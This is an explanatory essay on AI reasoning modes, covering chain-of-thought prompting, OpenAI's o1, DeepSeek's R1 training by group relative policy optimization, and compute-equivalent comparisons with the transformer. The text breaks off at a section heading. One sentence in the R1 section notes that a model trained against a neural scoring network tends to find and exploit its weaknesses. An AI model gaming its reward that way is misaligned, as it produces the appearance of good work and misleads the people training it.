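# Reasoning modes in AI: whether they are an advance as large as the transformer

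## What reasoning modes are and how they came about

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. A reasoning mode is a product setting in which the model uses this loop to write a long chain of intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind in September 2024. By the end of 2025, most new large language models wrote such steps without being asked, according to DeepLearning.AI's review *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*.

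People disagree about how big an advance reasoning modes were. One comparison is with the transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies nearly all current language models. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that on some benchmarks the training behind reasoning modes was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer.

### The transformer

Before 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, above all a design called the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. It computes the summary at token 500 from the summary at token 499, which it computed from the one at 498, and so on back to the start. Anything in the opening sentence therefore has to survive hundreds of updates before it can affect the end. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues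 (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrence and relied on attention, a mechanism that earlier systems had mostly used as an addition to recurrent networks. Each token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies a token's query with the keys of the other tokens to get a score for each pair, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and gives the token the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d_k for the length of a key, the whole operation is

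$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

and any token can draw on any other in a single step, however far apart they stand.

The larger effect was on training. A recurrent layer needs as many sequential steps as the text has tokens, however many processors are available, while an attention layer needs a fixed number. Because the whole training text is available from the start, the network can predict every token in it at once during training, with a mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones. The number of comparisons, however, grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. It beat the best earlier English-to-German translation systems by more than two points on BLEU, the standard score, using about 30% of the computation of the strongest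 of them. Transformers process tokens in parallel only when reading and training. When writing, they still produce one token at a time, each computed from everything before it, including their own earlier output.

### From prompts to o1 and R1

A model's output feeds back in as input, so what it writes on the way to an answer can help it with the rest. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions an early attempt to use this by Nye and colleagues, who had models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mostly for problems about computer programs. Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced the general version and the name "chain of thought" in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They put a few worked examples before the question. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The example spelled out that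 two cans of three make six and that five plus six is eleven, whereas an ordinary example would give only the answer. The model then wrote out similar steps for the new question. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

The method required no retraining, but it worked only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than before. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from the steps themselves or only from the extra computation involved in writing a longer output. They had the model write a row of dots instead of the steps and, in a separate test, write the steps after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than ordinary prompting, which suggests that the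 content of the steps mattered and that they had to come before the answer.

The worked examples were not essential. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" before the answer, which raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set. Eight worked examples still did somewhat better on GSM8K, at 48.7%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, adding the phrase slightly lowered accuracy.

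If a model does better when asked for steps, the natural next move is to train it to produce good steps unasked. OpenAI announced o1, a model trained this way, on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. OpenAI tested it on the 2024 papers of AIME, a fifteen-problem contest for strong American high-school students. Its existing model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI attributed the gain to applying reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to the chain of thought. It gave few details about the training. It also showed users a summary of the chains instead of the raw text, citing competitive advantage among its reasons.

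Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with scores close to o1's, along with its weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained and is still the best source on how reasoning training works. The simplest example it describes is a sister model, R1-Zero.

### Reasoning training, step by step

Developers first make a base model by pretraining a network on a huge body of text until it predicts that text well. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Companies normally then train a base model on human-written examples of good answers, but DeepSeek skipped that stage for R1-Zero. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, without suggesting how to reason.

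Each training step used 32 questions with checkable answers, from fields such as mathematics and programming. The model wrote 16 answers to every question, each with its own chain of thought. The answers differed because a model picks its tokens partly at random. A program then scored them, comparing the final answer with the reference answer for mathematics and running a set of tests for code. The model also earned a reward for using the markers properly, but none for the reasoning itself. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of the training data because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is right. They also chose not to have a second neural network score answers to these problems, because over a long training run a model tends to find and exploit the scoring network's weaknesses.

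Next comes the calculation that gives the method its name, group relative policy optimization. An answer's reward means little by itself, because some questions are easy. So the method compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If the G answers to a question have rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of answer i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

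where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only a single answer is right, its advantage is about 3.87: a rare success counts for more. And if all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the question teaches the model nothing. It has to hit on a right answer at least once before there is anything to reinforce.

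Finally the training program adjusts the model's weights, so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. The quantity it tries to increase, averaged over questions, is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{KL}\Big)$$

ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term is a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, and DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps. The cycle then starts again with new questions, and R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 cycles.

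Over the run, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with one attempt per problem. Its chains of thought also grew longer, though training didn't reward length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Around step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped. So even in this simple case, it is somewhat hard to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers.

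The starting figure can also mislead, because it comes from a raw base model, which nobody would offer as a product. DeepSeek-V3, the same base model after ordinary finishing, scores 39.2% on the same test, and the improvement from that score is much smaller, though still very large. But Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier R1-type model, so 39.2% probably overstates what ordinary methods achieve. The score from ordinary methods alone would presumably lie between the two.

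The reasoning training cost much less than pretraining. DeepSeek puts R1-Zero's run at 101,000 processor-hours, or $202,000 at rental prices, excluding the base model. Epoch AI estimates that the computing for DeepSeek-V3, the base model, cost about $6 million. It puts R1's reinforcement learning at about $1 million, which is well above DeepSeek's own figures but still about a sixth of the base model's cost.

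R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It followed this with ordinary training on about 800,000 examples and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. R1-Zero's simpler procedure had already produced nearly all of the mathematical ability, and the added stages mainly made the model more pleasant to use. They hardly changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%, but raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended requests, from 24.7% to 87.6%.

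### Asking for steps, training on steps, allowing more steps

"Reasoning" can refer to three interventions. Someone can prompt a model to reason in steps, as Kojima and colleagues did, which changes only the input. A developer can train the model on its steps, which changes the weights. Or a user or developer can allow more steps at answer time, by letting a chain run longer or by drawing many chains and taking the most common final answer. The computation used in this third way is called test-time compute.

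Reinforcement learning and extra computation at answer time are easy to confuse because reasoning models combine them. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, described o1 as applying the step-by-step idea both in training and in answering. OpenAI's charts show o1's AIME accuracy rising with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time spent on each answer. But a model can also use more computation to answer without being trained to reason. Guo and colleagues took 64 answers from GPT-4o to each AIME 2024 problem and counted the majority's answer, which raised the score from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 scores 79.8% with a single chain and 86.7% with majority voting. This isn't a controlled experiment, because GPT-4o is another company's model and differs from R1 in more than its reasoning training, and voting is only one way to use extra computation. Still, the gap is so large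 that repeated attempts alone can hardly explain R1's performance.

### Distillation

A model can also learn to reason through distillation, in which a developer has a strong model write out many solutions and trains another model to reproduce them token by token, with no trial and error. DeepSeek trained six smaller open models this way, using the 800,000 examples from R1's own training. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score.

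Guo and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning directly on one of the sizes, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. After more than 10,000 steps it reached 47.0%, while the same model trained on R1's examples reached 72.6%. At that size, training on a better reasoner's examples worked better than reinforcement learning and took far less computation, not counting what was used to train R1. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia also trained its Llama-Nemotron on output from R1, and that Microsoft used output from OpenAI's o3-mini to train Phi-4-reasoning, whose own reinforcement learning took less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of its pretraining.

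Distillation can happen by accident, which complicates any attempt to say what reinforcement learning did for a particular model. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, the team ran its procedure on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the version finished with conventional methods. The score is modest, but it can't have come from imitating o1, which appeared a month after Qwen2-Math-7B was released.

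### What users see at the end of 2026

In 2024, users who wanted reasoning had to pick a separate model, o1. Professional tools still offer separate models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* explains that business customers using the Work and Codex parts of ChatGPT choose a model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, and then one of its reasoning levels. In ordinary chat, according to Android Authority, Plus and Pro subscribers use a slider behind a speedometer icon, with settings that run from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro. Free users have a single Think button, which OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* recommends for harder questions.

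According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol answers at every setting from Instant to Extra High, and only Pro uses a different model. Free users likewise get GPT-5.6 Luna whether or not they press Think. Moving the slider below Pro therefore changes how much the model writes before it answers, but not its weights. Any reasoning training the model has had still affects its instant replies. Comparing the two settings shows how much the extra writing helps. Measuring the effect of the training would require a different experiment.

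A developer can also leave the amount of reasoning to the software. R1 has no setting for this, but to some extent it adjusts the length of its reasoning to the problem. It uses fewer than 100 tokens on 1 + 1, under 7,000 on the easier problems in a set from 2024 mathematics contests, and more than 18,000 on the hardest. No one programmed those lengths, and Guo and colleagues admit that R1 still reasons longer than it needs to on some simple questions. ChatGPT has used a router, which decides message by message whether a fast model or a reasoning model answers.

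### What "step change" could mean

Comparing a network design with a training method requires a common unit, and the usual candidate is computation. More pretraining computation reliably gives better benchmark scores, so one can measure a better method by how many times more computation the old method would need to produce the same improvement. This multiple is called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model scores 50%, and a new technique raises its score to 70% with almost no extra training computation. If a model without the technique would have needed ten times the training computation to reach 70%, the gain is 10.

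The unit is useful, but it depends on the benchmark, so a single technique can have a gain of 30 on one test and 1, meaning no gain, on another. The larger model in the comparison is often hypothetical, and Epoch AI points out that for very large gains there may not be enough text in existence to train it. The multiple also covers only training, so it leaves out the extra computation a model uses when it writes twenty times as many tokens per answer.

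When people call something a step change, they may mean the size of the improvement, which a compute-equivalent gain measures. They may instead mean a difference in kind, where a method makes possible something that more of the old effort would not have achieved. Attention let developers train on a whole text in parallel, and o1 gave them a second quantity to increase, the computation spent on each answer. Or they may mean breadth, which is how many tasks improve, regardless of how much the best of them does. An advance can be very large in one of these senses and unremarkable in another. When OpenAI had people compare anonymous replies from GPT-4o and o1-preview, the early version of o1, they preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but did not prefer it on some ordinary language tasks.

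## The case that reasoning training matched the transformer

Anson Ho and Arden Berg made the August 2025 estimate for Epoch AI by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o and seems to have used little extra training compute, yet o1 did far better on hard science and mathematics questions. Ho and Berg estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining to reach the same scores without reasoning training. Developers have been increasing training compute about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about twenty months.

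The strongest argument is that reasoning training, a cheap addition, had the same effect on several demanding tests as a tenfold larger pretraining run. Ho and Berg thought that on these tests it had plausibly outdone both the transformer and mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. They conceded that many earlier techniques for improving a model after pretraining had produced gains about as large, but thought reasoning training helped with more kinds of task.

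### From a score to an amount of compute

Within a family of models, benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute and tend to follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly near 0%, fastest in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Ho and Berg fitted such a curve to OpenAI's GPT models, found the amount of compute at which it reaches o1's score, and divided that amount by the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4o.

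A little algebra shows what the result depends on. Let s be the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, and C the pretraining compute. A standard sigmoid is

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+k\log_{10}C)}}$$

where a sets the position of the curve and k its steepness. The logit of a score is the natural logarithm of the odds, s/(1−s). Taking the logit of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

$$\mathrm{logit}(s)=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=a+k\log_{10}C$$

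Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds k to the logit. Now write the equation twice, once for the base model and once for a hypothetical larger model that matches the reasoning model's score without reasoning training. Subtracting one from the other removes a and leaves the ratio of the two amounts of compute, which is the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\text{gain}=10^{\left(\mathrm{logit}(s_{\text{reasoning}})-\mathrm{logit}(s_{\text{base}})\right)/k}$$

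Suppose, for illustration, that a base model scores 50%, its reasoning counterpart scores 75%, and k is 1.15, which means that ten times the compute would take a model from 50% to 76%. This value of k is invented because Ho and Berg don't give their fitted slopes. The logit of 50% is 0 and the logit of 75% is about 1.10. Dividing 1.10 by 1.15 gives 0.955, and 10 to the power of 0.955 is about 9, so the reasoning model's gain equals that from about nine times the compute.

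The answer is very sensitive to k, which appears in the exponent. The same formula gives these gains for three slopes and three invented pairs of scores:

| Base and reasoning scores | k = 0.8 | k = 1.15 | k = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 3.2x | 2.3x | 1.8x |
| 50% and 75% | 24x | 9x | 5x |
| 50% and 90% | 560x | 81x | 24x |

With k at 0.8, ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to 69%, and with k at 1.6 it takes the model to 83%. Either curve could fit a handful of noisy data points reasonably well, but in the middle row the first implies a gain of 24x and the second 5x. Small errors in the scores also change the estimate. If the 75% in the example were 72% or 78%, the 9x would become 6.6x or 12.6x. Errors matter more near the top of the scale. At the same slope, a change in score from 90% to 93% raises the estimated gain from 81x to 178x.

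Each benchmark also needs its own slope, because a slope taken from science questions won't give a sensible number for mathematics. On the AIME mathematics contest, OpenAI reports 12% for GPT-4o and 74% for o1. Those scores would give about 440x with k at 1.15, and k would have to be about 1.5 to bring that down to 100x.

### What Ho and Berg found

On GPQA diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about 9x. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on MATH level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, and on OTIS Mock AIME, practice problems in the style of AIME. They kept GPT-4o as the base model and compared it with o1-preview, with o1 at medium and high reasoning effort, and with o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, at high effort.

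Ho and Berg could not do the same for most other companies. DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok had too few models with known scores and compute to fit a good curve, Google's Gemini models lacked compute estimates, and Meta's Llama family had no clear reasoning model. They could do it for Anthropic by assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. Anthropic had described 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended thinking switched off, as an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet, which makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it.

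The Claude results resembled the OpenAI ones. Across the three benchmarks, the gains lay between 1x and 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x. But the OpenAI models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models gained more on MATH. The companies may have trained on different kinds of problem, but with so few models the difference could easily be noise.

The small amount of compute used for reasoning training matters as much to the argument as the size of the gain. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models in their comparison probably used less than 20% more training compute than their base models. Even at 20%, adjusting the gain for that extra compute only reduces it from 9x to 7.5x. The correction would be much larger for later models. OpenAI increased its reasoning training compute about tenfold between o1 and o3, and Epoch AI calculated that a few more increases of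 that size would match the total compute used in the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. Once a developer uses as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining, total compute doubles and a 9x gain shrinks to 4.5x.

OpenAI's use of compute is some evidence that reasoning training was a good substitute for more pretraining. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it chose to scale up post-training on a smaller model. OpenAI could have done a larger pretraining run, so it evidently expected more from post-training. The same analysis predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute again, so the choice may have reflected gains that took unusually little compute at the time.

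### Which way the errors run

Ho and Berg describe several features of their own method as "quite suspicious". The errors don't all bias the result in the same direction, and we can roughly estimate the size of some of them.

One problem is that companies improved their pretraining methods while increasing compute. The later GPT models scored higher for both reasons, but the fitted curve attributes the whole improvement to compute. The curve is therefore too steep, which makes k too large and the estimated gain from reasoning too small. If compute grew fourfold a year and better methods were worth another factor of three (Ho's earlier central estimate for pretraining), then each year's improvement reflects a twelvefold increase in effective compute, and the fitted slope is about 1.8 times too steep. Correcting it would turn 9x into roughly 50x. This is only a rough estimate, because nobody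 outside OpenAI knows how evenly its methods and compute advanced.

Better methods can also push the estimate up. The formula assumes the base model lies exactly on the curve. If OpenAI built GPT-4o with newer methods than earlier GPT models, and it therefore did better than the curve predicts for its compute, the formula counts the surplus as part of the gain from reasoning. In the example with k at 1.15, a base model that scores 50% where the curve predicts 45% inflates the gain by a factor of 1.5.

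The guesses about which models to pair probably inflate the estimate too. Ho and Berg call the step from GPT-4o to o3 the most speculative of their pairs, because OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1. If so, the calculation counts any gains from GPT-4.1 as gains from reasoning training. Anthropic also had about four months between the two Claude models to improve its data and other methods. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviewed the evidence on such improvements in February 2026 and guessed that together they reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability about tenfold a year. At that rate, four months of improvements would account for a factor of about two. That is more likely too high than too low, because the tenfold figure already includes reasoning training, and it would still leave a gain of around 5x for Claude.

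Too little data can make the slope too shallow or too steep, but as the table shows, a slope that is too shallow raises the gain by more than one that is too steep lowers it. Ho's review gives an example of how a short baseline can distort an estimate. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, methods would improve by a factor of five to the twelfth power, or about 240 million, every year.

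Contamination, where test questions or close variants of them get into the training data, can also make the gain look smaller or larger. The gain would look smaller if contamination raised the scores of the newer non-reasoning models, because that makes the curve steeper, and larger if it mainly raised the scores of the reasoning models. The second seems more likely in mathematics, since developers run reasoning training on large collections of problems much like those in the tests. Ho thinks that tuning for benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other work.

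Finally, the figure includes the effect of longer thinking at answer time, to which Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain in the Claude models. Whether that half belongs in the comparison is partly a matter of definition. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, one participant asked why reasoning training should count as a distortion. One could equally object that later models were more likely to use the transformer, and the obvious reply would be that adopting such methods is what algorithmic progress consists of. The same participant noted a possible difference: a reasoning model may be substituting computation at answer time for computation in training.

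These errors leave the gain very uncertain, but the bottom of the range, 1x, is hard to believe as an overall figure for mathematics, because R1-Zero improved greatly on AIME even compared with the version of its base model that had conventional post-training. The top of the range is much less secure, since the slope may have been underestimated, which would inflate the figure, or overestimated, which would hide a larger one. Ho and Berg call the numbers highly uncertain but fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks, which seems right.

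### Ten times by which measure

A very large gain is not necessarily as large as the transformer's, and Ho and Berg do not calculate the transformer's gain in their post. Researchers usually calculate it with a different method from theirs. For instance, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports experiments on a small version of GPT-2 that measured success by the model's loss, the error it makes in predicting ordinary text. In those experiments, a 2x gain means that a new technique reaches the same loss with half the compute.

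Loss and benchmark scores are related, but they aren't interchangeable. A better network design lowers the loss directly. DeepSeek's reasoning training doesn't reward better prediction of web pages, so the loss might not improve, or might even get slightly worse, while users see a great improvement in mathematics. A 10x figure for reasoning is therefore not directly comparable to a loss-based figure for the transformer, such as the 6x to 26x that one set of small experiments found, even though both are expressed in the same unit.

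A gain of 10x on selected benchmarks isn't enough to rank reasoning training with the transformer. Ho's review includes a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues, made before reasoning models existed, that individual improvements made after pretraining were usually worth between 5x and 30x. Few people would rank each of those techniques with the transformer. The case for reasoning training therefore has to rest on both the size and the breadth of its gains, and the calculation measures only the size.

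### Chollet, o3 and the ARC puzzles

Some of the boldest claims about reasoning models came before anyone had calculated the size of the gain. François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles run by ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find this fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

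In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, December 2024), Chollet announced that a preview of o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles kept from the public. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. Chollet called this a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" and wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

This is a stronger claim than Ho and Berg's. In Chollet's account, an ordinary language model holds millions of small programs absorbed from human writing, and a prompt retrieves one for the model to run. Enough training data can make such a model arbitrarily skilled at familiar tasks, but a new task requires combining several programs in a way no one has written down, which the model cannot do. Chollet argued that o3 could do this by writing a chain of thought, which served as the new program. Putting 5% and 75.7% into the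 formula, with the invented k of 1.15, gives a gain of about 3,500x, but this number means little because the earlier scores were too close to zero to fit a slope. If Chollet was right, the curve for ordinary pretraining levels off long before 75%, and no increase in pretraining compute would match o3's score.

The evidence was weaker than the announcement suggested. OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The model also drew six samples per puzzle for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher one. Chollet's explanation was a guess, as he acknowledged in the post. He supposed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought with a second model judging them, and that OpenAI had trained it on chains that experts had written and labelled. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described a month later, used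 neither method. This shows that a large improvement doesn't require either one, though it doesn't show how o3 worked. Chollet also concluded that "architecture is everything", but R1 has the same network design as its base model.

Mike Knoop, who founded the prize with Chollet, wrote for ARC Prize (2025) that the invention and scaling up of chain-of-thought reasoning "rivals the invention and scale up of transformers". Knoop argued that developers can now use reasoning systems to reliably automate a task, without new science, if the underlying model knows enough about the field and a program or instrument can check the results. This is a practitioner's judgement with no calculation behind it. In the same article, ARC Prize also gave a warning about the benchmark. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had correctly named the colours that ARC assigns to its numbers, although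 the test prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training, but could not say how much that had helped.

A jump on this test is also limited evidence of a general advance. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical large language model. It scored 45% on the original puzzles, nine times GPT-4o's score. Measured on ARC alone, its compute-equivalent gain would be very large, but it is a specialised puzzle-solver and can't replace a general model.

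ARC-AGI has since become much less useful for telling the best systems apart. By November 2026 the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached 98.5% on the original puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. In late 2024 Chollet had expected that o3 might score under 30% on that set, and a year later the best verified commercial model still scored only 37.6%. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it could carry its hidden reasoning over from move to move, and 70.3% in the standard setup that ARC Prize uses to compare companies.

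These results support Chollet's view that o3 was the start of something that could go much further. They can't show how much of the later progress came from reasoning training, because companies also made other improvements over the same two years. In September 2026, almost two years into the era of reasoning models, ARC Prize again used its strongest phrase, "step-function change", this time for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

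### No newer estimate, and one controlled experiment

Nobody seems to have published a new version of Ho and Berg's calculation. Epoch AI's list of its work on software progress shows none up to September 2026, and Ho's review from February still gives the 2025 figure of roughly 10x. The calculation has also become harder, because fitting the curve requires a run of models without reasoning training, and most new models now have it. Developers publish so little about the compute they use after pretraining that Ho thinks no one can reliably work out a trend. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, suggests that reinforcement learning has probably become substantially more efficient since o1 and o3, but acknowledges that the data are thin. If so, an estimate from the first reasoning models understates what the same training compute can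 achieve now.

A controlled experiment would remove much of the guesswork, because researchers would know exactly how much compute each model received and what they added afterwards. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes one on a small scale. The researchers pretrained models of 10 sizes with 11 compute budgets, the largest a thousand times the smallest. They then trained copies of the models to imitate example solutions to puzzles whose answers are sequences of moves. Some copies saw only the correct moves, while others saw written reasoning followed by the moves. Reinforcement learning came after this stage.

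Training on the moves alone made the first attempt more accurate at every scale. But when the researchers measured the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct, the benefit of training on the moves alone shrank as the models grew, and training on examples with reasoning did better, especially on the harder puzzles. Models with more pretraining also stayed ahead after this extra training.

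The study doesn't convert its results into a compute-equivalent gain, and its largest run was tiny compared with a commercial one. But it suggests that the benefit of training on reasoning depends on the model's size. That agrees with the early prompting experiments, in which writing out steps helped only the largest models, and with Ho's remark that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. The 10x figure therefore applies to models of about GPT-4o's scale. The gain was probably close to nothing for much smaller models, and no one has measured it for the much stronger models of 2026.

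## The case that the transformer was the larger advance

Ho and Berg ranked reasoning training above the transformer on some benchmarks but gave no figure for the transformer. Other researchers have published figures for it that range from single digits to several hundred. These figures differ mostly because the researchers compared the transformer with different older systems and assumed different amounts of compute.

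### Translation scores

The earliest evidence comes from translation, the task for which Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer. On a standard English-to-French test, their model beat every earlier single model with less than a quarter of the previous best one's training compute, a gain of at least 4x. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses compute figures from Vaswani and colleagues' paper to estimate a gain of 20x to 50x. The lower figure compares the smaller transformer, which took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations to train, with the best non-transformer model, which took 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The higher figure compares the larger transformer with an ensemble, a set of networks that pool their predictions, which took 1.2 × 10²¹. Ensembles use much more compute for a little more accuracy, so the 50x figure overstates the transformer's advantage.

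Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used a cleaner method, asking the transformer's inventors at what point in training it had caught up with an older system. It passed Seq2Seq, a recurrent system from 2014, about a fifth of the way through, having used 61 times less compute than Seq2Seq. It matched GNMT, which Google had published only a year before the transformer, with 9 times less compute. The 61x figure also includes three years of other people's improvements to translation systems, so it is a weaker measure of the transformer's own contribution.

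### An estimate from 230 language models

Anson Ho also led the best-known estimate for language modelling. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. Of these, 103 were transformers and most of the rest were recurrent networks. For each model they had the loss L, the number of parameters N, the amount of training data D and the date. They fitted a formula of this form:

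$$L=\sigma\left(\frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\,p}}+\frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,q}}\right)$$

The "effective" N and D are the actual values multiplied by a factor that grows every year to represent improving methods. The factor σ is 1 for other designs and below 1 for transformers, so it measures any advantage transformers had over other models of the same size and date with the same amount of data.

In the fitted model, transformers had a 4.6% lower loss than the other designs. Ho and colleagues then calculated how far they could shrink a transformer and its training data before its loss rose to that of the other designs, and found that it would need 7.2x less compute (95% interval 3.3x to 45.7x). A 4.6% difference in loss corresponds to that much compute because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. By their estimate, the 7x gain was about a fifth of all progress in pretraining methods over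 nine years, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If Ho had this figure in mind in 2025, that would explain why Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* called the 10x gain from reasoning "plausibly larger". But the interval reaches 46x, and the method applies the same σ to transformers of every size. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, that growth shows up in the yearly factor, as if later inventions had produced it. Transformers and large compute budgets also arrived at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

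### Training the two designs side by side

An experiment by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues avoids some of these problems. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised), they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text. They separately tuned each design's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

At a loss of 5.3, which even very small models can reach, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a harder target of 4.4, it needed 29 times less. Extending the fitted curves to the compute of leading models in 2017 gave an efficiency gain of about 77x. At 2023 compute, the gain from moving from the LSTM to early transformers was 352x.

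Gundlach and colleagues contrast their small-scale result of 7.9x with a 60x that they attribute to Ho and colleagues. The attribution looks like a slip, because the only similar number in Ho's paper is the 61x it quotes from Hernandez and Brown, for translation and against a 2014 system. Ho's own estimate for runs of 10²⁵ operations is 7.2x. It is close to Gundlach's 7.9x only by coincidence, since the 7.9x is for runs around ten billion times smaller. At a similar scale, Gundlach's estimate is higher than Ho's, the reverse of the original contrast. For runs of 10²² operations, roughly the size of Gundlach's 2023 case, Ho and colleagues put the gain at 6.6x and no higher than about 28x. Gundlach's figure is 352x, more than ten times that upper limit.

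### Why the gain grows with compute

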